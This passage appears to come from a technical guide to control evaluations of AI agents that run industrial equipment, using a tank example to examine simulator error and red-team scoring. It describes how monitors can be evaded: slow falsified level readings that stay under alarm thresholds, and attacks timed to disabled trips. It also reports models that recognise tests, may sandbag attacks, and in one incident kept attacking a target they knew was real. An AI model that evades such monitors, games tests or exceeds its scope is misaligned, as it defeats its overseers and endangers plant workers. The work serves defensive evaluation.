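
In a control evaluation this error would hide harm, because every attack appears to fail in a tank simulator that never predicts an overflow.

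More data didn't solve the problem and partly reversed it. Singh trained further simulators on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data, and one of them predicted motion in MuJoCo more accurately than the released model up to 100 steps ahead. But when the developers' policy ran in that simulator, the robot fell in 39 per cent of imagined episodes. A red team using it would report many falls that MuJoCo doesn't produce. Singh attributes part of this to mistakes in how he trained these simulators.

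In Singh's comparison of 19 versions of the released model, running a trusted policy inside the simulator was a better check than prediction accuracy. It ranked the versions by how well their policies walked, while accuracy over one or eight steps ranked them partly backwards. He treats this as a secondary result, since all 19 came from the same original and the check may only measure how far each had drifted from it. For a tank, the evaluator can easily do the equivalent by running a month of ordinary operation through the simulator. If the simulator produces overflows that never happened, the overflows found by the red team are suspect too.

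Singh's first measure of success also rewarded robots that stood still. The two most damaged simulators he tested produced policies that never moved and never fell, and the measure ranked them third and fourth out of nine. A harm rate reported without a measure of useful work likewise rewards systems that do nothing.

The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and nobody else has reproduced it.

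### Sorting the successes

After the scored runs, the evaluator has to find out which of the attacks that caused harm in the simulator depend on the simulator's errors. Four checks can settle many of these cases before anyone uses the physical equipment. It makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

An evaluator can check whether an attack works only in the simulator by repeating it with a smaller time step. Suppose the simulator reads the pump command every 10 seconds and assumes that it holds until the next reading. A red-team program scores well by turning the pump on at each reading and off 2 seconds later. With the trip left out, the simulated pump never stops and the tank overflows after 200 seconds. In the plant, the pump would run a fifth of the time and the level would reach 3.2 m. If the evaluator repeats the attack with 5-second steps, the simulated level after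 200 seconds is 3.5 m, and with 1-second steps it is 3.2 m. A result that keeps changing as the step shrinks comes from the simulator's arithmetic.

**The evaluator can check the mass and energy balances.** Raising the tank level from 3.0 to 4.0 m takes 10 cubic metres of liquid. If the log shows that only 8 flowed in, the simulator created the other 2. For a robot arm, the evaluator can compare the energy of its motion with the energy that the motors and gravity supplied. Simulated collisions sometimes add energy because the program lets two parts overlap slightly and then pushes them apart too hard.

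Runs that fail a balance check are wrong, and some that pass may be too. A simulated pump that delivers 10 per cent too much still passes if the extra liquid appears in the log. Singh found the same limit with a related check that compared the robot's predicted joint angles with its predicted joint speeds, because the two can agree even when the predicted motion is wrong.

Varying the simulator's parameters shows whether an attack depends on their exact values. Suppose an attack runs the pump at full flow for 205 seconds, again with the trip left out. The tank overflows at the nominal flow of 0.05 cubic metres a second, but not at any flow below 0.0488. If engineers know the real flow only to within 5 per cent, they can't tell whether the attack would work. The evaluator should keep it, because the real pump may be strong enough, and should give the red team a chance to repair it. Running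 the pump for 215 seconds would overflow the tank across the whole 5 per cent range, so the attack needed only a slightly longer run.

**Repeating the attack in a second simulator** can catch errors that the other checks miss, as the MuJoCo runs did for ANYmal D. This works best if different people built the second simulator using a different method. If both simulators take the valve's closing time from the same data sheet, any error in that figure will affect both, and comparing them won't reveal it. Singh's MuJoCo model was not fully independent, because he calibrated it on the same recording he used to train the networks.

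If the simulators disagree, the evaluator should find the quantity on which they differ, such as the flow through a half-closed valve, and have someone measure it rather than settle the matter by majority vote. Attacks that pass all four checks are the best candidates to repeat on physical equipment. Undecided attacks should count as harmful until a measurement rules them out.

Checking only the successful attacks biases the harm rate downward, because the checks can remove successes but never add any. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed and the checks remove 6, which leaves a harm rate of 14 per cent. Some of the other 80 may have failed only because of a simulator error. The evaluator repeats a random 20 of them in the second simulator, and one causes an overflow. Scaled up to all 80, that is about 4 more successes, so a better estimate is 18 per cent. This estimate is rough because it relies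 on one success in 20, so the evaluator should repeat all 80 if the second simulator is fast enough.

### Models that recognise the test

A red team may use an AI model as its attacker, and current models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. The transcripts were chats and coding sessions, so the scores don't apply directly to industrial plants.

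A simulated plant may be easier to recognise. The level might start at exactly 3.000 m in every run, the sensor might have no noise, and the clock might pause while the agent is reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its stronger models notice inconsistent tool outputs and synthetic data more easily. Newer models may therefore recognise a simulator that earlier models did not.

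Models differ in how they act on this knowledge. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57 per cent of runs without that line and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they cover only one task.

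A study by OpenAI researchers found a difference in the other direction. The researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use. Infobae reports that the models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered a lot. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers note that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

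An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that models always behave better in tests. Developers don't always publish an estimate of the effect either. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but cheema found little or no estimate of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour.

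Recognition is a serious problem for a test of what a model chooses to do. Suppose an agent would misuse the pump in 5 per cent of real opportunities, but it recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. The tests would show misuse in only 1 per cent of cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

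A control evaluation with an instructed attacker depends much less on keeping the test secret. The red team tells the model to cause an overflow, and the evaluator measures whether the safeguards stop it. The model's own inclinations don't affect the result, so it doesn't matter if the model knows the tank is simulated.

A model that recognises the test can still distort the result by holding back. Li and colleagues list deliberate underperformance as a risk in tests of ability, and a red-team attack is a test of ability. A model could attack badly on purpose so that weak safeguards pass. The evaluator can check for this by including some runs with a known weakness, such as a disabled trip, and seeing whether the model finds it. If the model misses weaknesses that human attackers find easily, a low harm rate is poor evidence that the safeguards work. But finding the planted weakness doesn't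 prove full effort, because the model might also recognise that it was planted.

The blue team's monitor may also be an AI model. If it recognises the simulation and raises alarms more readily than it would in the plant, it will catch more attacks in the test than in deployment. Its inputs therefore need to look realistic, even if those of the attacker, which is instructed to attack, do not. Evaluators can check this by giving the monitor ordinary records from the plant and from the simulator and comparing how often it raises an alarm.

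Models can make the reverse mistake and treat a real system as a simulated one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how this contributed to the breaches that the company disclosed in July 2026. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a breach. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued.

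The instruction to attack should list the machines in scope. Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have prevented its incidents, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Opus 4.7 continued even after it recognised a real target, so the physical disconnection from the plant must hold whether or not the model identifies a target as real.

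## Attacks that exploit what the simulator leaves out

When an attack succeeds only in the simulator, the evaluator has a log of the success to examine. But an attack that would work in the plant and has no effect in the simulator produces only a run that looks harmless, so a red team that keeps its best-scoring attacks will drop it. To find these attacks, the evaluator has to start from what the simulator leaves out.

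Five kinds of omission can hide a real attack.

| What is missing | Example at the tank | What the simulator shows |
|---|---|---|
| A variable | Pressure in the inlet pipe | A normal level while the pipe bursts |
| A timescale | Fatigue in a pipe joint | No harm in a ten-minute run |
| A connection | One power supply for the monitor and the trip | Two safeguards that fail only separately |
| The condition of protective equipment | A corroded trip valve | A valve that closes as fast as a new one |
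| Human response | Operators who no longer trust an alarm | An operator who always takes the same time to respond |

### A pressure surge in the inlet pipe

Pressure is a good example of a missing variable. If a valve suddenly stops water that is moving through a pipe, the pressure at the valve rises, and the rise travels back along the pipe as a wave. A mild version causes the bang in household pipes when someone shuts a tap quickly. The textbook formula for the rise is

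$$\Delta p = \rho\, c\, \Delta v$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the liquid, $c$ is the speed of the wave and $\Delta v$ is the change in the liquid's speed. For water that moves at 2 m/s and stops suddenly, with a wave speed of 1,200 m/s, this gives 1,000 × 1,200 × 2 = 2.4 million pascals, or 2.4 MPa. That is about 24 times atmospheric pressure, on top of the pressure already in the pipe. Many water pipes have a rating of only 1 or 1.6 MPa.

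At full flow, the liquid in the tank's inlet pipe would move at this speed if the pipe were about 18 cm across. A simulator that tracks only tank levels shows no problem when the valve slams shut. The command even looks helpful, because the level stops rising. A blue team worried about overflow might therefore skip review of every command that reduces the inflow.

The full rise occurs only if the valve closes before the wave travels to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes 1 second in a 600 m pipe. If the valve takes 20 seconds to close and the flow falls steadily, the rise is about a twentieth as large, or 0.12 MPa. Closing in 20 seconds is also well within the 40-second limit for being sure of preventing an overflow. A blue team that chose the closing time in a level-only simulator would pick the fastest valve available, because the simulator leaves out the pressure rise.

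### Slow damage, shared supplies and failed protection

Some harm builds up over many runs. Suppose a pipe joint can survive 100,000 pressure cycles of a certain size. At 10 cycles a day, it lasts about 27 years. If an agent causes one cycle a minute, the joint lasts 69 days, yet a ten-minute run uses up only 0.01 per cent of its life. A monitor that judges each command separately will miss this too, since no single cycle is unusual. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant over a period of months.

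The evaluator doesn't have to simulate all 69 days. Engineers estimate fatigue by counting cycles and adding up the fraction of the part's life that each one uses. A simulator can keep the same running total, and the evaluator can then estimate how many days of the red team's behaviour would use up the joint's life.

Safeguards look more independent than they are when the simulator leaves out connections between them. Suppose a monitor misses 1 attack in 100 and the trip fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, they happen together 1 time in 10,000. If both devices also need a power supply that is down 1 time in 1,000, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. That figure is far too low if the agent can switch the supply off.

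A simulator usually contains each safeguard as a separate piece of code, so the safeguards stay independent unless someone programs a link between them. The evaluator should use the plant's drawings to trace the power, network and air supplies of every safeguard. What a device does when it loses power also matters. For example, a trip that needs power to keep the pump running will stop the pump if the supply fails.

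Protective equipment may also be out of order when it is needed, as the switch at Buncefield was. Suppose a level switch fails about once in 50 years and technicians test it once a year. A failure then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the switch is dead about 1 per cent of the time. An accidental overfill at a random moment therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of happening while the switch is dead. But a hostile agent that can read the maintenance log can wait for a day when the switch is out of service.

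The simulator should therefore not use the average. The evaluator should run some attacks with each protective device disabled. If the harm rate in those runs is unacceptable, the plant needs a rule that removes the agent's control of the pump whenever the trip is out of service.

Human response is hard to simulate because it depends on what happened earlier. If an alarm has been false 50 times this month, operators may take longer to check it, or silence it. An agent that can set off alarms can cause this before it does anything harmful, so a simulation based on response times from a quiet week may underestimate the delay. Plant records can help because they often show how quickly people acknowledged an alarm after a run of false ones. A simulation that leaves people out can also overstate harm, because someone walking past may notice a leak that no instrument detects.

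### Why data from normal operation misleads

Outside the range of its data, a fitted model's error depends on the level to which the attacker brings the tank. Suppose the tank drains by gravity, so that the outflow is proportional to the square root of the level, and is 0.02 cubic metres a second at 3.0 m. An engineer fits a straight line to the data from 2.8 to 3.2 m. Within that range, the line is wrong by less than 0.1 per cent. At 0.5 m, it overstates the outflow by 43 per cent, and at zero it predicts an outflow of 0.01 cubic metres a second from an empty tank. At 4.0 m the error is only about 1 per cent, so the line could support a claim about overflow but not one about the tank running dry.

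Feedback control causes a less obvious problem. The plant's level controller slows the pump whenever the level is high, so the recordings never include full flow into a nearly full tank, which is the condition an overflow attack needs. A model trained on these recordings may learn that a level above 3.1 m tends to fall, without learning that the controller was bringing it down. If an agent overrides the controller, such a model predicts a falling level while the real tank keeps filling.

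Combinations of commands make the gap much larger. Ten pumps and valves that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, and operators may use only 20 of them. A random disturbance will usually leave the plant close to one of those 20, but an attacker has good reason to choose among the other 1,004, because designers and operators have probably given them less thought.

Engineers can reduce the problem by collecting data from planned tests in which they change one input at a time and, where it is safe, switch off the feedback.

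### Alarms that compare the plant with a model

Many plants use a model during operation as well as in tests. An alarm program uses the model to predict each sensor reading, then compares the prediction with the actual reading. The difference is called the residual, and a large residual suggests a fault or an attack.

*Grounds for Suspicion*, a 2021 paper by Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, uses a common version of this alarm. The program combines the residuals from all the sensors and scales them by their usual spread. For a single sensor, the calculation is

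$$z = \left(\frac{y - \hat{y}}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is the reading, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $\sigma$ is the usual size of the residual. The alarm sounds when $z$ passes a threshold, which engineers set by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate.

Azzam and colleagues allowed a false alarm in 5 per cent of checks. If the residuals follow a bell curve and $\sigma$ is 10 mm, the alarm sounds at a residual of about 20 mm. Their simulated plant ran a check every 1.8 seconds, so 5 per cent would mean 100 false alarms an hour, which no control-room operator would tolerate. To get one false alarm a day, the threshold would have to rise to about 43 mm.

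A worse model needs a wider threshold because its ordinary errors are part of the residual. If $\sigma$ is 50 mm instead of 10 mm, limiting false alarms to one a day requires a threshold of about 0.21 m. That is slightly more than the distance between the tank's trip level and its rim, and an attacker can hide any smaller error they add to the level reading.

### What a one per cent metering error hides

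A false reading that drifts slowly enough can get past even a narrow threshold. Most of these alarms correct their model with every new reading to keep small errors from building up. These corrections make the prediction follow the false reading, so the residual stays small while the true level moves away.

The alternative is to predict the level from the flow meters alone, but then the meters' errors accumulate. Suppose a pump fills the tank at 0.05 cubic metres a second and another empties it at the same rate, so the level should stay at 3.0 m. If the inflow is really 1 per cent higher than its meter reads, the tank gains 0.0005 cubic metres a second:

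$$\frac{0.0005}{10} \times 3{,}600 = 0.18 \text{ m per hour}$$

If the level rises by 0.18 m an hour, it covers the 1 m between the normal level and the rim in about 5.6 hours, while the model still predicts 3.0 m. To keep the alarm from sounding during an eight-hour shift when the model's error grows at this rate, engineers have to set the threshold at 1.44 m, and the tank will overflow before the error gets that large. An agent that can falsify the level reading can therefore overfill the tank at this rate without setting off the alarm.

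More accurate meters delay the overflow but don't prevent it. With an error of 0.1 per cent, the tank takes 56 hours to overflow. If both meters are wrong by 1 per cent in opposite directions, it takes 2.8 hours.

The plant needs an independent measurement of the level itself. A level sensor that is off by 10 mm in the morning is usually still off by about 10 mm in the evening, whereas an error in a flow accumulates in the predicted level all day. An alarm that sounds when an accurate second sensor differs from the first by 50 mm will catch this drift in about 17 minutes. The second sensor should work on a different principle, because two floats in the same foam may both stick at once. It also needs its own wiring and power, and the agent must have no way to change its reading. The independent trip also uses such a measurement, and would act after about 4.4 hours if its sensor worked.

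A simulator with perfect flow meters hides this weakness because the blue team can set the threshold tight enough to catch every drift. Short runs hide it too, so each simulated run has to cover at least 5.6 hours of plant time. That is easy in software, but 300 attempts of that length would take 70 days on one hardware rig.

### An early warning for slow drifts

Azzam and colleagues propose a warning that doesn't depend on detecting the attack. At each moment, their program works out how far the true state of the plant could be from the estimated state if an undetected attack were under way. It then checks whether any state within that distance is unsafe.

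In a simple version using the tank, suppose an undetected attack could have moved the true level up to 0.7 m from the estimate. If the estimate is 3.0 m, the true level is between 2.3 and 3.7 m, so there is no cause for a warning. If the estimate is 3.4 m, the true level could be as high as 4.1 m, and the top 7 per cent of the possible range is above the rim.

The program also predicts the plant's state about 15 minutes ahead and repeats the check at every step. It computes a suspicion score

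$$S = \frac{f}{1 + l}$$

where $l$ is the number of steps until the possible range first reaches the unsafe region and $f$ is the share of the range that lies inside it. In a plant with many variables, the range is an ellipsoid, and its volume takes the place of the length in the tank example. The program calculates the ellipsoid's shape in advance, which makes the check fast enough to run between sensor readings. A score of 0.004 gives a low-level warning and a score of 0.5 a high-level one.

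The team simulated two attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. One attack falsified the level reading in a reactor from hour 30, and the reactor overflowed about 37 hours later. The ordinary alarm did not respond in time, but the new method gave a high-level warning about 19 hours before the overflow. The other attack began while operators were lowering the reactor's pressure, which made the plant seem to be moving away from danger. The method gave a high-level warning about 13 hours before the damage.

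The low-level warning was much less useful. In the attack on the level reading, it was on most of the time before the attack started. Azzam and colleagues accept that this could make the method hard to use, and suggest that operators respond to low-level warnings by collecting data rather than intervening. They also argue that false-alarm rates are the wrong measure, because the method warns that an attack could succeed, not that one is happening. But they suggest switching to a backup controller after a high-level warning, so a plant manager would want to know how often that would happen in a year without attacks.

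Both tests were simulations, and the program's model of the plant came from the simulated plant it was protecting. A real plant would have physics that the model omits.

The method also assumes that the error an undetected attack can cause stays within a fixed limit, which is true if deviations tend to shrink on their own. In the tank with equal pumped flows, they don't, so the possible error keeps growing until the tank could overflow regardless of the estimated level. Adding a second level sensor to such a tank would help more than improving the calculation.

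### A drifting sensor in a simulated timber kiln

AI models may also miss a sensor drift that a fixed threshold misses. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reports on a 2026 test by the Swedish research institute RISE in which AI agents monitored a timber-drying kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnosed faults and requested actions within set limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged.

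The agents weren't hostile, so the trial was not a control evaluation, but it is relevant because a blue team may want to use an AI model as its monitor, and a hostile agent could falsify a sensor in the same gradual way. The article doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so we can't tell from the trial how often a current model would miss such a fault.

It also isn't clear whether the agents had enough information to find the sensor's drift. If the moisture sensor was the only instrument affected by the timber's moisture, they couldn't have detected it. If they could also see the timber's weight or the kiln's heat use, a careful monitor might have noticed that the readings conflicted. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that an agent's performance is limited by what its tools let it see. An evaluator who repeats the trial should give the same data to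 an experienced kiln operator. If the operator can't find the fault either, the plant needs another sensor.

RISE is working on giving agents more context, such as what each sensor measures, where it is and which values are reasonable. For example, a temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. This context would help agents notice readings that are plainly wrong for the process, but it would probably help less with a slow drift, because every false reading can stay within the reasonable range.

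The trial is part of OTTO, a project to connect industrial control systems securely to modern digital infrastructure. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, funds the project, which runs until April 2029 according to the agency's page *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*.

### Listing the omissions

Process engineers already use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for consequences that nobody has thought of. People who know the plant go through it section by section and apply guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late", to quantities such as flow and pressure. For each combination, they ask what could cause it and what would follow.

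An evaluator can apply the same set of words, such as "early" and "faster", to every command the agent can send. For "close the inlet valve", "early" might raise the question of what happens if the valve closes before the pump stops, and "faster" raises the pressure surge from closing it too quickly. The evaluator then adds a column to the study for whether the simulator would show each consequence, where a "no" marks an omission that could hide an attack.

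Ordinary studies usually leave out cases where two unrelated things go wrong at once, because this rarely happens by chance. A hostile agent can make them coincide on purpose, so the team should also consider pairs of deviations wherever the agent can cause both.

Once an omission is on the list, engineers can add the missing effect to the simulator or make it irrelevant. For the surge, they could fit a valve that physically can't close in less than 20 seconds, so the evaluator would no longer need to simulate pressure from fast closing. If neither is practical, the evaluator should report the omission with the result. Singh and colleagues make the remaining risk a formal part of any test environment's description. In their example of a warehouse robot on a test stand, the remaining risk includes contact with people, which the stand doesn't represent, and untried combinations of delays.

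### Counting an exit from the checked range as harm

No list of the simulator's omissions will be complete, but evaluators can catch some of the unlisted ones with a scoring rule. Whenever an attack takes the simulator outside its domain of validity, they stop the run and count it as a win for the red team.

This works because the domain covers commands as well as physical states. Nobody can list every physical effect that a simulator omits, but evaluators can compare the agent's commands with the ones engineers used when they checked the simulator against the plant. Suppose the engineers never closed the inlet valve in less than 10 seconds. If the red team closes it in 1 second, the run counts as harm, even if the evaluator doesn't know about pressure surges and the simulated level looks normal. That result gives people a reason to find out what closing the valve quickly does.

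The rule can miss an ordinary command that becomes harmful because a valve is corroded or an operator is distracted, since the command stays within the domain. It also misses slow damage unless the domain limits how often a command may be repeated, and it misses unusual combinations of commands if the domain only sets a separate range for each one.

The evaluator should report attacks that leave the simulator's domain separately from those that cause simulated harm. If 3 of 100 attacks cause an overflow inside the domain and 12 others leave it, the harm rate for the 100 attacks is between 3 and 15 per cent, provided the simulator is accurate inside its domain. Reporting only the 15 per cent would hide the fact that the outcomes of 12 attacks are unknown.

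A similar rule appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying to earn a high score. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) deals with programs that must learn from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything on the real system. The method learns several models from the recordings and treats a situation as unknown if the models' predictions differ too much. Entering an unknown situation ends the simulated run with a large penalty. As a result, a policy's score in this pessimistic model is a lower limit on its score in the real system, apart from some error terms.

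The penalty in *MOReL* teaches the program to stay where the model is reliable, but a red team in a control evaluation gains by leaving that region and will deliberately look for its limits.

A strong objection to counting every exit from the simulator's checked range as a red-team win is that this rule fails too many safe systems. Suppose engineers have checked a tank simulator only up to a level of 3.7 m. The red team can win every time by running the pump at full flow for 140 seconds, which takes the level past 3.7 m. In the real plant, a trip would stop the pump at 3.8 m. The evaluation therefore reports a harm rate of 100 per cent for a tank that may be well protected.

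In this case the remedy is inexpensive, because a test with water at 3.9 m would extend the domain past the point where the trip acts. Where measurements would be dangerous or expensive, the blue team can add a safeguard that refuses commands outside the domain. The safeguard will refuse some useful commands, and the blue team can use the measure of useful work to find out how much is lost. If the loss is too great, that is a good reason to pay for the measurements.

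The objection to counting exits as harm is stronger for claims that need less fidelity. An exit doesn't show that an attack route exists, since nobody knows what would have happened next. The rule can also distort a comparison of two safeguards if one lets the agent go just a little further beyond the checked range. It suits claims that harm stays below a stated rate or that no attack succeeds, because for those claims wrongly treating an unchecked run as safe is worse than wrongly treating it as harmful.

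Even there, easy ways to leave the domain can distract the red team from attacks that the simulator could have tested properly. The evaluator can prevent this by reserving some of the red team's attempts for runs in which the test software blocks any command that would leave the domain, so that only simulated harm counts toward the score.

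## Calculating how far simulator error weakens a result

Counting exits from the checked range as harm accounts for states that nobody has measured. The simulator still has errors inside that range, and an evaluator who knows their size can calculate how much they could change the harm rate. The possible change is often large enough to weaken the result seriously, because an error that looks negligible in one step can outweigh the evidence from hundreds of clean runs.

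### What clean runs show on their own

As calculated earlier, if one attack policy fails in all 300 independent runs, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 1 per cent. For other numbers of runs, if all fail, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs (the rule of three).

People who monitor drug safety have the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends the rule for them and notes that it also works for subgroups of patients. Runs can be grouped by attack policy in the same way. If the 300 clean runs were 30 runs each of ten policies, the limit for any one policy is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A stricter confidence level also raises the limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*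 gives a formula for any confidence level. At 99 per cent confidence, 300 clean runs give a limit of about 1.5 per cent.

All of these limits describe the tested attack policy in the tested simulator.

### From the simulator to the plant

To extend the result to the plant, the evaluator needs to measure how much the simulator differs from it. The evaluator divides the attack into $H$ steps of one second. For each state and command, the simulator and the plant each have a probability distribution over the next state. The total variation distance between these distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any event at the next step. For example, if the plant's level sensor freezes in 1 step in 1,000, the simulated sensor never freezes, and everything else matches, the distance is 0.001.

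Let $e$ be the largest distance in any state and for any command. A short argument then limits the difference in harm.

1. Imagine a run that takes its first $k$ steps in the simulator and the rest in the plant, and let $p_k$ be its probability of harm. Then $p_0$ is the harm rate in the plant and $p_H$ is the harm rate in the simulator.
2. Compare $p_k$ with $p_{k+1}$. Both runs take their first $k$ steps in the simulator. One then takes the next step in the plant and the other takes it in the simulator. After that, both continue in the plant.
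3. From any given next state, the two runs have the same chance of harm. Only the probabilities of reaching those states differ, and they differ by at most $e$. So $p_k$ and $p_{k+1}$ differ by at most $e$.
4. Going from $p_0$ to $p_H$ takes $H$ of these changes, so

$$|p_{\text{plant}} - p_{\text{simulator}}| \le H e$$

With 200 steps and an $e$ of 0.001, the added term is 20 percentage points, and the limit on harm rises from 1 per cent to 21 per cent. Running the attack 30,000 times instead of 300 lowers the limit only to 20.01 per cent.

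| Largest error per step, $e$ | Added over 200 steps | Limit after 300 clean runs | Limit after 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.00005 | 1% | 2% | 1.01% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 3% | 2.01% |
| 0.001 | 20% | 21% | 20.01% |
| 0.005 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

To hold the added term to 1 per cent, the engineers need an $e$ of 0.00005, or 1 step in 20,000.

The 21 per cent is the highest harm rate for the plant that the evidence does not rule out, and the true rate may well be zero. The 95 per cent confidence covers only chance variation in the runs, not error in $e$. If the engineers' figure for $e$ also has 95 per cent confidence, the two hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

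The argument assumes that the agent and the safeguards behave the same way in the simulator and on the real equipment, given the same state. The state therefore has to include everything they respond to, such as the clock and the operator's display. An agent that acts differently because it recognises the simulator breaks the assumption, even if the simulator models the liquid perfectly.

### Whether the limit is too cautious

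An evaluator who dislikes the 21 per cent might hope that a better proof would lower it. It would, but only slightly. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, study when one probabilistic model can stand in for another. They present a sharper limit, which they credit to Bian and Abate:

$$|p_{\text{plant}} - p_{\text{simulator}}| \le 1 - (1-e)^H$$

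For 200 steps and an $e$ of 0.001, this gives a limit of 18.1 percentage points instead of 20. They also construct a case that reaches the limit exactly, so no proof can lower the limit without more information about the error.

The frozen sensor could produce such a case. If the sensor has a 0.001 chance of freezing in each step, it has an 18.1 per cent chance of freezing at some point in 200 steps. If every freeze leads to an overflow, the plant's harm rate is 18.1 per cent, while the simulator's is zero.

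Simulator error weakens a result more when the attack is long. In the earlier example, an error in a flow meter let an agent overfill the tank in about 5.6 hours, or 20,000 one-second steps. For an attack of that length, an $e$ of 0.001 gives no useful limit, and keeping the added term to 1 per cent would require an $e$ of 0.0000005.

The limit is tighter for attacks that end early. Spork and colleagues give another version of it, from work by Haesaert and colleagues, that replaces $H$ with the expected number of steps until harm has either happened or become impossible. If a monitor locks the agent out after 50 steps on average, the added term falls from 20 to 5 percentage points. This version requires that harm become impossible under the same conditions in the simulator and the plant, so it doesn't apply if the agent can undo the lockout in the plant but not in the simulator.

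The rule of three also gives the plant time needed to establish a small $e$. Suppose an error means that the plant does something the simulator rules out, such as freezing a sensor. To show that this happens in fewer than 1 step in 20,000, engineers need to run the plant for about 60,000 steps without seeing it. Running 300 real attacks of 200 steps each would take the same plant time. The simulator still helps, because none of the 60,000 steps has to endanger anyone and engineers can use the same measurements for every attack policy. But these benefits depend on the simulator being as accurate during an attack as during the harmless steps.

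### The simulation lemma

The limit $He$ is a special case of the simulation lemma from reinforcement learning. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh on how a program should explore an unfamiliar environment. Kearns and Singh studied how wrong the program's forecast of its total reward could be when its model of the environment is imperfect. If the only reward is 1 point for causing harm, given at most once per run, the expected total reward is the probability of harm.

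The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the lemma in two parts. The first bounds the difference in reward by the distance between the probabilities of whole runs, and the second breaks that difference down into errors at single steps.

The general lemma matters when the harm endpoint is an amount. Suppose the evaluator counts the seconds of overflow in a 200-second run. An error in an early step can now affect every later second, so the limit grows with the square of the number of steps:

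$$\frac{e\,H(H-1)}{2} = \frac{0.001 \times 200 \times 199}{2} = 19.9 \text{ seconds}$$

At full flow, 19.9 seconds of overflow spills about 1 cubic metre. So even if attacks cause no spill in the simulator, they could still spill an average of 1 cubic metre each in the plant.

Lobel and Parr found that this standard form overstates the error because it adds a further $e$ at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong, so the total can exceed 100 per cent of runs. They instead track the share of probability on which the simulator and the real system still match, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. For the tank, this lowers the limit from 19.9 seconds to 18.6. The improvement is much larger when runs are long or the simulator is poor, but in those cases even the better limit is usually too weak to be useful.

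### Average error and an attacker who can choose

The limit requires $e$ to hold in every state and for every command, but validation usually produces only an average over logged data. An average error of 0.001 could mean that the simulator is off by 0.001 everywhere, or that it is exactly right in 99.9 per cent of logged situations and completely wrong in the other 0.1 per cent.

In a year of logs, 0.1 per cent is just under nine hours. Those hours might all come from one day of maintenance, when the pump ran at full flow with the outlet closed, a situation in which the simulator gets the level wrong. Operators rarely put the tank in that state, but an attack policy can do so deliberately, and once may be enough. If the attack spends 1 of its 200 steps there, its average error is 1/200, or 0.005, which is five times the logged average. Since 200 × 0.005 = 1, the calculation no longer puts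 any limit on the harm.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, put a number on this. Their coverage constant, $\kappa$, limits how many times more often a policy can visit a situation than the data contain it. The average error along the attack is then at most $\kappa$ times the average error on the data:

$$\bar e_{\text{attack}} \le \kappa\, \bar e_{\text{data}}$$

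In the maintenance example, $\kappa$ is 5. If the logs never contain the situation, no finite $\kappa$ exists. Dann and colleagues say the guarantee is void when the data don't cover the states an adversary will visit. This is usually the case for the tank, since nobody has logged full flow at 3.9 m.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma that uses an average error but adds a penalty for the difference between the tested policy and the one that collected the data. This works well if the two policies are similar. A hostile agent has no reason to act like the operators whose actions were logged, so the penalty will be large.

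It is better to average the simulator's error over the states that the attack visits in the simulator. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma with this average. The four-step argument above leads to the same average, because each imagined run reaches the step in question through the simulator, so errors in other states are not added to the sum. The evaluator can therefore list the states and commands in the red team's runs and ask engineers to check those against the plant. For an attack that fills the tank at full flow, this means checking one pump setting at levels from 3.0 m upwards, which is far less work than checking everything. The result covers only that attack policy, and a new policy may need new measurements.

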